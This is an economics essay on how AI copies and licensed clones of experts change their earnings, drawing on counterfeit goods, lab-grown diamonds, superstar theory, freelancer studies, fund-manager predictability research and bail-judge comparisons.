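De Beers, which dominated diamond mining for most of the twentieth century, said in 2025 that wholesale prices of laboratory-grown diamonds had fallen by roughly 90%. The figure deserves some caution, because De Beers sells natural diamonds and benefits when customers believe that laboratory-grown ones don't hold their value. But its decision that year to close Lightbox, the laboratory-grown jewellery brand it had launched in 2018, is consistent with a steep fall in prices. Growers had kept adding capacity, and competition pushed the price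 down towards the cost of production, as it does for the copies in Grossman and Shapiro's model.

Natural diamonds have also become cheaper, though by much less. Laboratory-grown stones are one plausible cause, because many American couples now choose them for engagement rings. But Chinese demand for diamonds weakened over the same years, and prices had been unusually high during the pandemic, when people who couldn't travel bought jewellery instead. We can't distinguish these causes from the overall price alone. A steeper fall in the sizes that couples choose for engagement rings would suggest that laboratory-grown stones were responsible, while a similar fall across all sizes would suggest weaker Chinese demand and the end of the pandemic boom. With pearls, it took decades to become clear that prices wouldn't recover.

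The copies have also changed how laboratories describe diamonds. GIA, which created the standard grades for colour and clarity, used them for laboratory-grown stones until October 2025, when it replaced them with two broad categories, "premium" and "standard". GIA explained that nearly all laboratory-grown diamonds fall within a narrow range of colour and clarity, so a detailed scale is no longer much use for distinguishing them. Freelancers' proposals lost value in a similar way once AI could write good ones for everybody. Grades are still useful to buyers of natural stones, which vary a great deal.

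The change also helps sellers of natural diamonds, because buyers can no longer compare two GIA reports and find the same grades on stones with very different prices. Buyers now have less information about how closely a laboratory-grown diamond matches a natural one. Sellers can use the separate scale for natural diamonds to justify a higher price, even though the laboratory-grown stone may look as good or better.

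### What carries over to advice

The parts of an expert's service correspond to the parts of a luxury good, though less exactly in some cases than in others.

| | Fake watch or shoe | Cultured pearl or laboratory-grown diamond | AI copy of an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible quality | Close to the original | Nearly identical | Polish and tone, as good or better |
| Quality in use | Much worse | About the same | Worse, equal or better, depending on the task |
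| Status | Shared with the original until someone looks closely | Depends on whether people care about its origin | Only if the copy carries the expert's name |
| Who can tell the difference | Most buyers | A laboratory | Sometimes nobody, if the advice is a credence good |

The models of fake goods apply best to an AI copy that is clearly worse than the expert. Clients who need only rough guidance use the copy, those with difficult problems pay for the original, and the expert's name becomes better known but less exclusive. A licensed clone would have much the same effects, except that the expert would get a share of the sales revenue.

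They work badly when the copy is as good as the original. In the watch example, an original sells for $95 because 30 people would pay at least $70 extra for its quality. If copies had the same quality, nobody would pay more than $25, the copy's price, for an original that costs $65 to make. The maker would have to stop, unless buyers valued something the copy lacked. Natural pearls kept such an appeal for a few collectors. In 2014 a pair that had belonged to Empress Eugénie of France sold for $3.3 million, according to Doyle, the auction house that sold them. But the pearls' famous owner and their rarity probably account for much of that price, and collectors' demand didn't bring back the thousands of divers. A few celebrated experts might likewise keep clients who want them personally, while the ordinary market for their kind of advice shrinks.

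A copy of an expert's judgment can also be better than the original, as when Claude chose experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers. The shoe companies' advertising gains depended on people discovering a brand through a poor copy and then paying for something better. A client who discovers an adviser through a copy that gives better answers than she does has no such reason to hire her, unless he wants something besides the answer.

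Pearls and diamonds make the outlook for experts seem worse than it is, because an expert's client often needs someone to answer for the advice, while a pearl buyer has no such need. An audit client, for example, needs someone to be liable if the findings are wrong, and even a perfect copy of the findings can't give him that. The comparison is closer for people who sell opinions without accepting liability, such as newsletter writers, forecasters and many coaches.

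An expert also can't count on free advertising from imitation. Counterfeit shoes publicized a brand because they carried its logo. If an AI system gives a client the substance of a tax lawyer's published views without mentioning her, he may never learn that she exists. She then faces competition from the copy, as the cheap shoe lines did, but gets none of the publicity that helped the expensive ones.

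## Earnings at the top: more clients and closer substitutes

An expert who sells her time can serve only so many clients, however good she is. A licensed clone removes that limit because it can talk to thousands of people at once, but the same technology lets other people offer close imitations of her. Records and films expanded the audiences of singers and actors in a similar way, and economists have studied why a few performers became so rich.

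### Rosen's superstars

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives the standard explanation of why a few people in some professions earn enormous amounts although they are only slightly better than their rivals, a pattern now called the superstar effect. In Rosen's explanation, customers must see lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, and serving one more customer must take little extra money or effort. His example of poor substitution is a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than her colleagues, for whom most patients would pay more than 10% extra. A performer meets the second condition by putting in about the same effort whether ten people come or a thousand.

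Income is price times customers, so it rises faster than talent if talent raises both. A singer who is 10% better than another might charge 15% more and draw an audience 50% larger, which would give her 72.5% more income.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a later version of the theory, in which the best entertainers end up in the biggest theatres. A theatre of size s that hires an entertainer of talent t takes in

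revenue = π(s × t)^(1/φ)

where π is the price level and φ measures how hard it is to put on large shows. Suppose one entertainer is twice as talented as another and plays a theatre twice as big, so that s × t is four times as large. If φ is 2, her show takes in twice as much as the other's. If a new technology cuts φ to 1, it takes in four times as much, though she is no more talented than before.

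Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent* that being the best doesn't guarantee riches in Rosen's theory. A singer far better than everyone else may earn the most by charging a high price to a few people. If several singers are equally good, one of them will serve the whole market, because the cost of making a recording is then spread over the most copies. But the others would undercut her if she charged more than her average cost, so she would be popular but poor. A free AI copy that matches an expert puts the expert in much the same position.

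### Fame without greater talent

Moshe Adler proposed a different explanation in 1985. He thinks that many artists are good enough to be stars, but the public needs only a few. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about her, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the papers. Both are easier when the artist is well known, so people prefer artists who are already popular. Luck may give one of several equally talented artists a small early lead, which then grows on its own. Artists also try to create that lead, for example by buying copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list.

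Adler retells Marshall Missner's account of how Albert Einstein became famous. Missner thought that Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger had contributed as much to science as Einstein. In 1921 Einstein came to New York with a Zionist delegation, and thousands of the city's Jews went to the port to greet the group. Newspapers reported that the crowd had come for Einstein and relativity. The interviews that followed helped make him the symbol of genius.

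If AI can copy an expert's advice exactly, she can no longer charge for it under Rosen's theory, but she can under Adler's, because an equally good rival can't win customers away from a popular star even with a lower price. An investor whose letters everyone in the business discusses might therefore keep subscribers who could get equally good analysis for free. Patients gain much less from seeing a dermatologist whose name other people know. This kind of fame seems likely to protect people who publish opinions, but to do little for most people who solve private problems.

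### Television's local stars

Koenig used the launch of television stations to test Rosen's theory. Successful entertainers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and television gave them audiences about ten times as large or more. Early stations had to film near their antennas, so each launch gave only local entertainers a bigger audience. The government set the order of launches using fixed features of each place, such as its population, so local entertainers' success is unlikely to have influenced it. Koenig compared 722 local labour markets using the US censuses from 1940 to 1970.

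A new television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who were in the top 1% of all American earners, from about 4% to 8%. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The number with middling pay fell, and the number with low pay rose. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a television signal, including areas where nobody was filming.

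Two events make it more likely that television caused these changes. In 1948 regulators found an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top pay didn't change in the places that narrowly missed getting a station. Then in 1956 the videotape recorder let companies film in one place and broadcast everywhere, and the local gains disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been a favourite on a Los Angeles station, failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at mall openings.

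Koenig looked up the television stars of 1950 in the 1940 census and found that about 60% were already in the top tenth of earners and fewer than 5% were in the bottom tenth. If clones work the same way, they will mostly enlarge the audiences of experts who are already well known.

But the television evidence only shows the effect of a larger market, because television didn't offer viewers a free imitation of Pandit. Koenig also expects no superstar effect in work where one person's talent can easily replace another's, and AI may be making more expert work like that.

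### Two advisers

An invented example combines the larger market with closer substitutes. An adviser's advice is worth 10 units to each client, and her rival's is worth 9. The rival has time for everyone, and competition has pushed his price down to his cost, which is assumed to be zero. Clients will pay the better adviser at most 1, because at any higher price they would do better with the rival. She sees 50 clients in person and earns 50.

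Now she licenses a clone that is as good as she is and costs nothing to run. It serves 100,000 clients at the same price, so she earns 100,000. Then somebody releases a free imitation of her that gives advice worth 9.5. Clients will pay only 0.5 for the licensed clone, and her income falls to 50,000.

| Client's best alternative | Most a client will pay her | Income from 50 clients in person | Income from a clone with 100,000 clients |
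|---|---|---|---|
| Rival adviser (9) | 1 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Free imitation (9.5) | 0.5 | 25 | 50,000 |
| Better free imitation (9.9) | 0.1 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Exact free copy (10) | 0 for content | 0 | 0 |

Her income from content is the gap in quality times the number of clients. The clone multiplies her clients by 2,000, so she would earn less than she did in person only if the gap shrank to less than a 2,000th of its old size. But few experts could find 100,000 clients. If only 80 people in the world need her specialty, a clone that reaches all of them earns her 40 once the gap has halved, which is less than the 50 she earned in person with 50 clients and no imitations.

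The rival does worse than she does. Nobody will pay for advice worth 9 when advice worth 9.5 is free, so he can sell only what the imitation lacks, such as someone to hold responsible. Television hurt the middle of the entertainment business in a similar way.

The quality of her clone matters as much as her own. If its advice is worth 9.6, clients will pay only 0.1 for it because they can get the imitation free, and she earns 10,000. If its advice is worth 9.4, nobody will pay for it, and she earns 25 by seeing 50 clients herself. Her clone therefore needs something that imitators can't get, perhaps her private case notes, because they can build nearly the same clone from her published writing alone.

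If an exact copy of her judgment is free, she can sell only assurance and association. Suppose each client would pay 0.2 for her to take responsibility for the answer. If she could do this for all 100,000 answers without reading them, she would earn 20,000, less the cost of any mistakes. If she has to check each answer and has time for only 50, she earns 10. Association may also be hard to sell to many clients, because a founder who tells investors that a famous scientist advises him will impress them less if 100,000 other people can say the same.

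The example may also understate what the star earned before cheap copying, because it assumes that the rival had time for everyone. Lex Borghans and Loek Groot showed in 1998 that cheap copying may add nothing to a star's income if artists were scarce before. Adler illustrates their argument with two artists and two customers. One artist's work is worth $1 to each customer, and the better artist's is worth $2. If each artist can serve only one customer, they charge $1 and $2. Once copying is free, either artist could serve both customers. If the better artist asked for $1.50, the other could take both customers by charging $0.25, so the better artist can charge no more than $1. She then earns $2 from the two customers, the same as before.

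The same can happen to the advisers. If each is fully booked with 50 clients, they can charge 10 and 9 per client, so the better one earns 500 before she is cloned, not 50. If her clone then competes for the same 100 clients, her price falls to 1 and her income to 100. She needs more than 500 clients to gain from the clone, or more than 1,000 if there is also a free imitation worth 9.5, so the clone must reach many people who had no adviser before.

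### Freelancers with good records

Freelancers mostly sell their own time, not AI clones of themselves, so their earnings show what closer substitutes do to experts whose market doesn't grow much. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 people on the online marketplace Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading saw their monthly jobs fall by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected work. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022.

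Hui and colleagues found no sign that freelancers with stronger records lost less, whether they measured those records by past earnings, number of past jobs, success rate, hourly rate or the platform's "Top Rated" badge. Some of the estimates suggest that these freelancers lost more, but many of these are too noisy to distinguish from zero. The three researchers call the evidence for larger losses "suggestive" in the paper, but present it as a firm finding in their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*

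Their explanation is that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a high reputation. In the two-adviser example, this corresponds to a smaller gap between the advisers. It's also possible that the better freelancers lost work because they charged more and didn't cut their prices much. The data can't separate these explanations, and the sample ends five months after ChatGPT's release, when the tools were far weaker than they are now.

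Other early studies found that the losses fell on different workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one in which earnings fell most in high-volume or lower-quality work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Teutloff and colleagues that separates work AI can replace from work it helps with. Demand fell for writing and translation, most sharply for short jobs. In work such as machine-learning programming, where AI helps more, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Skill seems to have paid better where using AI still took a skilled person.

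*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers a longer period, with data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang predicted each freelancer's number of contracts per quarter from four kinds of information: self-description, education and experience, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction, and compared work that AI can largely do, such as translation, with work that it can't, such as audio production.

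After ChatGPT's release, reputation's contribution to predicted demand fell by 2.9% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work. The combined contribution of reputation, credentials and self-description fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters of the data, the changes were larger, with the combined contribution down 10.1% and that of price up 1.8%. Part of the fall follows automatically from the method, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, and demand fell by 7%. But the fall in demand can't explain why price came to matter more. Siddiq and Zhang also found that clients in exposed work moved towards cheaper freelancers, and that freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage.

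This seems to contradict the evidence from Freelancer.com, where employers gave past reviews more weight once AI could write good proposals. The results may differ because AI had improved the applications on Freelancer.com in 2023 and 2024, while Siddiq and Zhang looked at a wider range of work over a longer period. If AI has since made the work itself more alike, clients have less reason to care about a freelancer's record. The growing effect fits this explanation, though the two platforms may just have different clients. Siddiq and Zhang had profiles and hourly rates only from March 2026, and their data leave out anyone who had closed an account by then.

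Skilled freelancers shifted more of their bids to low- and mid-value jobs, according to research reported in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Raj, one of the researchers, thinks this may be because AI lets less skilled people compete with them.

Some kinds of work have become more valuable, according to OpenAI and Upwork, which benefit if clients believe this. Their study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), found that fixed-price jobs involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other jobs in the same category and month. Clients may not pay exactly the budget they post, and a bigger budget may be for a bigger project. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while postings for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace.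 Upwork (2026) also says that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more an hour, but this could be because people who already charged more have moved into AI work.

None of these freelancers is a superstar in Rosen's sense. They sell small jobs to one client at a time, and average monthly pay in Hui and colleagues' sample was only around $200. Their losses suggest what happens to a good practitioner without a famous name, but are a poor guide to the prospects of an expert who can sell a clone to the public.

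### Licensed clones on sale

The best-known commercial success among clones is that of Becky Kennedy, a clinical psychologist famous for her parenting advice. Her company, Good Inside, has sold more than 100,000 subscriptions and took in $34 million last year, according to *I was one of the internet's first influencers* (Bennahum, 2026). Subscribers get round-the-clock access to an AI model trained on her work. The figures come from the company, and David Bennahum has a reason to choose an impressive example because he runs Onix, which sells clones of experts.

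The figures imply at most about $340 a year per subscription. This doesn't measure the clone's value alone, because the subscription includes other things and Kennedy was famous before she offered it. She reportedly raised $10 million to build the service. Fine-tuning is cheap, so copying her style was probably a small part of the cost.

Greg Buzek's chatbot, at $30 a month, is at the other end of the market. At that price, an expert would need about 1,100 subscribers to take in $400,000 a year, before paying for the software. A consultant with a few dozen corporate clients may find it hard to attract that many. A clone like Alisa Cohn's, meant for people who can't afford the expert, is more likely to add to her income. Fake shoes hurt a brand's cheapest lines most, which suggests that a clone is safest for an expert who sells no cheap products.

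Delphi, another start-up, sells coaches, authors and other experts the software to build and charge for clones of themselves. Like Onix, it needs clients to believe that a clone gives them something a general AI model can't. Bennahum claims that small models trained on one clinician's lifetime of writing and speaking already beat the leading general models on tasks in her field, but he gives no evidence. If he is right, an expert can charge for her clone's better answers, especially if she trains it on material she has never published. If a free general model answers equally well, she can't charge for the clone's content, as with the exact copy in the two-adviser example.

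Bennahum expects clones of qualified experts to do best where mistakes are serious, as with illness or money, and expects charismatic influencers to keep fields such as fashion and travel. People care more about qualifications when they are ill, but they also care more about who is responsible if the advice is wrong. An expert can't check thousands of private conversations a day. She could accept liability for answers she has never seen, which would be risky, or the clone could come with a disclaimer. With a disclaimer, subscribers who can get the same content free are paying mainly for her name.

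## Pay for judgment that a model cannot predict

A client with enough records of an expert's past decisions can also train a model on them and check how many of her new decisions it predicts. He has little reason to pay a high price for the ones it predicts, because the model could have made them for almost nothing. Her residual judgment is the part of her decisions that the model fails to predict. Where it fails, she may have noticed something that the model had no data on, or she may have made a mistake.

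American mutual funds pool many people's savings and invest them. They are a good place to find out which, because they have to publish their holdings and anyone can check later how those holdings performed.

### Predicting fund managers

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, studied 1,706 actively managed US stock funds between 1990 and 2023. For each stock in a fund, a neural network predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell some or hold over the next quarter. A change of less than 1% counted as a hold. The network was trained on five years of data and tested on the next two. The researchers repeated this starting from each new quarter. The inputs were the fund's earlier holdings, returns and inflows of money, facts about each company, what similar funds were doing, and interest rates.

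The network was right 71% of the time. A simpler rule, which always guesses the manager's most common action in the training period, was right 52% of the time. The simple rule got fewer than half the decisions right for 44% of managers, compared with 11% for the network.

The 71% is easy to overinterpret. It includes decisions to do nothing, some of which may reflect missing data. Some funds reported their holdings only twice a year, and Cohen and colleagues filled the gaps with the last known figures, which would make a fund appear not to have traded in the missing quarter. They also scored the network only on stocks that a fund had owned throughout the previous eight quarters, so it never had to predict which new stock a manager would pick. Each prediction started from the manager's real holdings and covered only the next quarter. If the errors were independent, the network would get a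 stock right four quarters in a row only about 25% of the time. A copy that ran the fund alone would soon drift from what the manager would have done.

Managers were easier to predict if they had been in the job longer or ran several funds, and harder to predict if they had more of their own money in the fund or more competitors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that long-serving managers settle into habits, while a personal stake or a crowded market pushes people to look for something new.

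These differences are small, though. By the paper's estimates, ten more years in the job make a manager about 2.4 percentage points more predictable. An extra million dollars of her own money makes her about 3 points less predictable, and 100 more competing funds about 1 point less. Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, worked out several such effects from an earlier version and found that some were tiny and others impossibly large. By one estimate, a typical difference in fund size changes predictability by nearly 3,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks like a units error, and the same estimate appears in the 2026 version.

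### What the surprising managers earned

Cohen and colleagues sorted the funds into fifths by how predictable they were. Over the next four quarters, the least predictable fifth beat similar funds by 0.36% and the most predictable fifth trailed them by 0.42%. The gap of 0.79% (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding) is about equal to the average fund's yearly management fee.

The same pattern appears among individual stocks. Within a typical fund, the stocks on which the network predicted wrongly returned 7.98% a year, and the others returned 7.07%. Cohen and colleagues also ranked stocks by how well the network predicted what all their holders would do. The least predictable fifth returned 4.24 percentage points a year more than the most predictable fifth, or 3.86 points after adjustment for five common sources of risk and return.

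The 4.24-point gap counts a stock as unpredictable whether managers surprised the network by buying it or by selling it, so it doesn't measure the profit on managers' unusual ideas. If a manager unexpectedly sells a stock that then rises, the rise adds to the gap even though selling was a mistake. Managers' decisions were also harder to predict for growth companies and for those that spend heavily on research, so the gap may partly reflect the type of company. The 0.79% is smaller but avoids the first problem, because it measures what the funds themselves earned.

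### Why pay might follow the unpredictable part

*Mimicking Finance* also contains a model of pay, which adapts Spence's signalling theory. A manager does two kinds of work. Routine work R is what an AI model could predict, and original work N is the rest. Together they produce the fund's extra return:

α = A[aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on routine work, ρ sets how easily routine and original work can replace each other, and A scales the result. Original work costs a skilled manager less than it costs a weak one.

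Before AI, investors see only the total of routine and original work, R + N. Weak managers can easily raise this total with routine trades, so they make many of them and look as busy as skilled managers. A skilled manager gains little from original work that nobody can tell apart from routine work, so she does little of it. In this pooling outcome, all managers earn the same. Once AI lets investors predict R, they subtract it from the total to find N. Skilled managers then do more original work than weak ones and earn more, which is a separating outcome.

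An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let a and ρ both be one half, A be 4 and R be 1, so the formula becomes (1 + √N)². A unit of original work costs a skilled manager 2 and a weak one 3. For simplicity, suppose nobody does original work before AI. Afterwards, each manager is paid what she produces and chooses the amount of original work that maximizes her pay minus its cost.

| | Before AI, either manager | After AI, weak manager | After AI, skilled manager |
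|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Extra return, which sets pay | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Cost of original work | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Pay minus cost | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |

The weak manager could match the skilled one's pay of 4, but doing so would cost her 3 and leave her with 1. So pay becomes more unequal, even though both managers are better off.

The gain for both managers depends on another of the paper's assumptions, that routine work stays at a fixed level after AI arrives. Routine trades are useful in the formula, and Cohen and colleagues say that managers make too many of them before AI. If each manager had done 4 units of routine work before AI instead of 1, each would have produced 4 without any original work, and the weak manager would be worse off after AI arrives. The model also leaves out that one fund's gain over the market comes largely at other investors' expense. Cohen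 and colleagues argue that original research makes share prices more accurate, which would benefit everyone, but they don't measure this.

### Reuter's objections

Jonathan Reuter, a finance professor at Boston College, discussed the paper at a conference in December 2025. He called it provocative but doubted several steps in its argument from prediction to pay.

The 71% figure is a poor guide to how much of a manager's job a machine could take over, because it covers only whether a fund buys, sells or holds, and a fund's results also depend on how much it trades and when. Reuter joked that he could predict Cohen's presentation style and success at publishing without being able to replicate either. The paper counts a manager who adds 1% to a holding the same as one who doubles it, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the researchers have left trade size to future work. Size may also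 be predictable, since Scholl and Calinescu (2025), in *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions*, trained a model on how much of each stock funds hold.

He also doubted that unpredictable trades show skill. A fund may be hard to predict because it has drifted from its usual style, and a predictable fund may do badly because its investors keep moving money in and out. The paper answers part of this. The gap between funds stays between 0.78% and 0.82% after three different adjustments for risk. Predictability also still matters after allowing for how far a fund's holdings differ from its benchmark index, but in that test a manager who is 10 points more predictable earns only about 0.1% less over the following year.

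In a public lecture at Nanyang Business School, *Mimicking Finance* (2026), Cohen replied that the higher returns persist across decades, so they can't just be noise. That is a fair reply to the claim that unpredictable trades are random, since random trades would earn average returns at best, but it doesn't show that the managers were skilled. The paper finds that funds with larger inflows are less predictable, and new money can push up the price of stocks a fund already owns. None of its performance tests accounts for these flows.

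Reuter's objection about information seems harder to answer. A fund company already knows why its managers traded, how each trade performed and how much money investors moved. Reuter expects AI mainly to narrow the gap between what the company knows and what academics and competitors can measure. If so, employers have little new reason to change what they pay. The paper's data can't show whether pay changed, because they end only 14 months after ChatGPT appeared. The type of network the paper uses also dates from 1997, so a determined investor could have tried something similar long before ChatGPT.

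Ordinary savers know much less about funds than fund companies do. About half of American households have money in mutual funds, according to NBER's *Fund Flows, Returns, and Mutual Fund Managers’ Pay*. If AI gives these savers or their advisers a cheap way to see how routine a fund's decisions are, it would probably affect managers through the money savers move rather than through anything new the managers' employers learn.

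The link to pay is untested, because *Mimicking Finance* has no data on what managers earn. Reuter offered income data from a study of mortgage applications. Median income was $222,000 for managers who ran only passive funds, which follow an index and should be the easiest to predict, and $380,000 for those who ran only active funds. The gap fits the theory, but the comparison is between two different jobs and includes only 45 passive managers. Reuter wants to know whether, among active managers, the less predictable ones earn more.

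*Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers*, which uses US Census records, found that pay depends mainly on how much money a manager looks after, though good returns also raise bonuses. Judgment that a model cannot predict would therefore raise a manager's pay mostly by attracting investors. Fees don't yet reflect this judgment much. *Mimicking Finance* estimates that a fund that charges one percentage point more is only about 0.8 points less predictable. Cohen told Bloomberg that the study is less about replacing managers than about "repricing what their predictable versus unpredictable activity is actually worth", though this repricing is still a forecast.

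### Who holds the imitation

On Freelancer.com, AI made good workers harder to find because it wrote attentive proposals for people who hadn't considered the job carefully. In the fund model, AI makes good managers easier to find. The effect depends on who uses the imitation. A seller uses it to produce work that looks skilled, which makes her harder to tell apart from better sellers. A buyer can use it to work out what any competent seller would have done, and then examine how a particular seller's work differs from that.

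To pay for judgment that a model cannot predict, a buyer needs records of many past decisions and how they turned out. Fund investors have both. The owner of a small factory who hires an employment lawyer once has neither, because the lawyer's other cases are confidential and he may never learn whether her advice was right. An insurer that pays for thousands of similar cases a year is much better placed.

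Managers may also disguise their habits, as Cohen and colleagues expect. A weak manager could do this cheaply by adding random trades, which no model could predict. Investors would then have to use returns to tell original work from noise, which takes a very long time for a single manager. Suppose luck moves a fund's yearly return about 5 percentage points above or below its peers'. A manager with a true advantage of 0.36 points a year would need about 770 years of results before an investor could rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. With an advantage of 2 points, she would need 25 years. Cohen and colleagues could detect the smaller difference only because they pooled so many funds. An investor could use their evidence to choose a group of unpredictable funds, but it would be little help in judging whether a particular manager deserves her pay.

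### Judges and emergency doctors

Bail judges offer a better test, because each makes many similar decisions and the results are known fairly soon. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and should detain only people who would otherwise miss court or commit another crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so differences in results mostly reflect the judges. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the paper estimates it from the judges who released nearly everyone.

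They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had released people at random.

Angelova and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. The skilled judges did clearly better than this model of their decisions, and the others did clearly worse. Both groups used the recorded facts similarly, so the difference came from the part of their decisions that those facts didn't predict. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to things the algorithm didn't know, such as mental health and money problems, while the less skilled ones gave more weight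 to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk people after one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) had also found signs that judges treat noise as useful information.

So judgment that a model cannot predict can have negative value. A city that paid judges for being unpredictable would mostly reward bad decisions. It couldn't have used experience to identify the skilled judges, who had served for about as long as the others.

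Psychologists have made this comparison for decades, usually with a simple equation that imitates an expert. They split her accuracy, r, into a part that the equation captures and a part that it misses:

r = G·R_s·R_e + C·√(1 − R_s²)·√(1 − R_e²)

R_e measures how well the recorded facts can predict the truth, G measures how close the expert's rule is to the best one, and R_s measures how consistently she follows her own rule. C measures whether her departures from that rule capture information missing from the recorded facts. The equation that imitates her always follows her rule exactly, so its accuracy is G·R_e.

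If G is 0.9, R_e is 0.7 and R_s is 0.8, the imitation scores 0.63, while the expert scores 0.50 if her residual judgment adds nothing useful. She beats the imitation only if C is above about 0.29, because her insights have to make up for her lapses.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 such studies from medicine, business and other fields. The imitation was more accurate than the person in 42 of 52 tasks. Its average advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the part of experts' judgment the equation doesn't capture adds about as much accuracy as their inconsistency takes away. However, most of these studies gave people written case descriptions, so the experts had little chance to notice anything missing from the equation.

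Emergency room doctors do have that chance. Two papers study patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut, whom hospitals often assess with a standard score based on nine facts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) sets out a statistical test of whether doctors add anything that no algorithm could get from the same facts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) explains that a doctor who can pick out the high-risk patients from a group with the same nine facts must be using other information. The evidence suggests that doctors do this, but it doesn't show how much the extra information is worth, or whether a score with more than nine facts would still miss it.

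No study has modeled an individual expert to see which of their judgments the model would fail to predict. TasteVal compared AI models with human researchers, but it didn't model any individual researcher.

### How long the residual lasts

How much of an expert's work is unpredictable depends on the model and the data as well as on the expert. *Mimicking Finance* used a simple network and public data. A fund company that added its managers' emails, meeting notes and research would probably predict more. Even the simple network became slightly more accurate towards the end of the period, perhaps because more funds had begun to invest by formula. Cohen said in Singapore that what a model can predict keeps changing, so managers have to keep finding new ideas.

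However, Cohen and colleagues found that the returns hadn't shrunk by 2023. If anything, the gap between the least and most predictable stocks was larger in recent years. AI agents that pick stocks don't seem to have closed it either. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six language models trade 56 large American companies in simulations of a rising market, a long decline and a crash. Across 91 runs, Wang could not distinguish any model's return from luck after adjusting for the market and common investment styles. The agents' choices did little better than random stocks from the same sector. These were small and mid-size models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

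Testing stronger models on past markets is also difficult, because their training data may include the outcomes. When Wang asked one model how stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. The network in *Mimicking Finance* avoids this problem because it was trained only on data from before the years it predicted.

An insight loses its value to an expert once a model learns it, but it may still be valuable to her clients. If every fund learns to spot the same undervalued companies, their prices rise and nobody profits from spotting them. But if a doctor's way of spotting a dangerous bleed becomes part of the standard score, it still saves patients, though she can no longer charge extra for it. So hospitals have good reason to record what their best doctors notice, even though this gives the doctors less reason to tell them.

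## Licences, examinations and proof of who did the work

An insurer with thousands of similar cases can work out which lawyers are good, but a factory owner who hires one lawyer in ten years can't. AI has also made a lawyer's memos a poor guide to her skill. The owner can pay for his own check or rely on someone else's, such as a licence, an examination or a record of who did the work.

### When a check is worth the money

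Verification cost is what a buyer must spend to find out who did the work and whether it is right. Paying it makes sense when it is less than the loss the buyer expects from choosing without checking.

Suppose bad advice would cost the factory owner 2,000 dollars. Thoroughly checking a lawyer, including calls to former clients and a second opinion, costs 400 dollars and always shows whether she is good. Three in ten unknown lawyers are bad, so hiring one without checking costs him 600 dollars on average. If he checks until he finds a good one, he will check 1.43 lawyers on average and spend 571 dollars. Only one in fifty well-known lawyers is bad, an expected loss of 40 dollars, so they are not worth checking. A good unknown lawyer must therefore charge about 531 dollars less than an equally good well-known one.

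Now suppose AI helps more unskilled people look like lawyers, and six in ten unknown ones are bad.

| Dollars | Three in ten unknown lawyers are bad | Six in ten are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from hiring an unknown lawyer blind | 600 | 1,200 |
| Average cost of checking until he finds a good one | 571 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss from hiring a well-known lawyer blind | 40 | 40 |
| Discount a good newcomer must offer | 531 | 960 |

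Her discount nearly doubles, though her skill and the price of a check are unchanged. If bad advice would cost only 200 dollars, he would never check, and a discount of 56 or 116 dollars would be enough. Newcomers can still build a record on small jobs, but free AI competes most on those jobs.

People seem to check AI output more carefully when checking takes less effort or when they can see the consequences of a mistake more clearly, according to research described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

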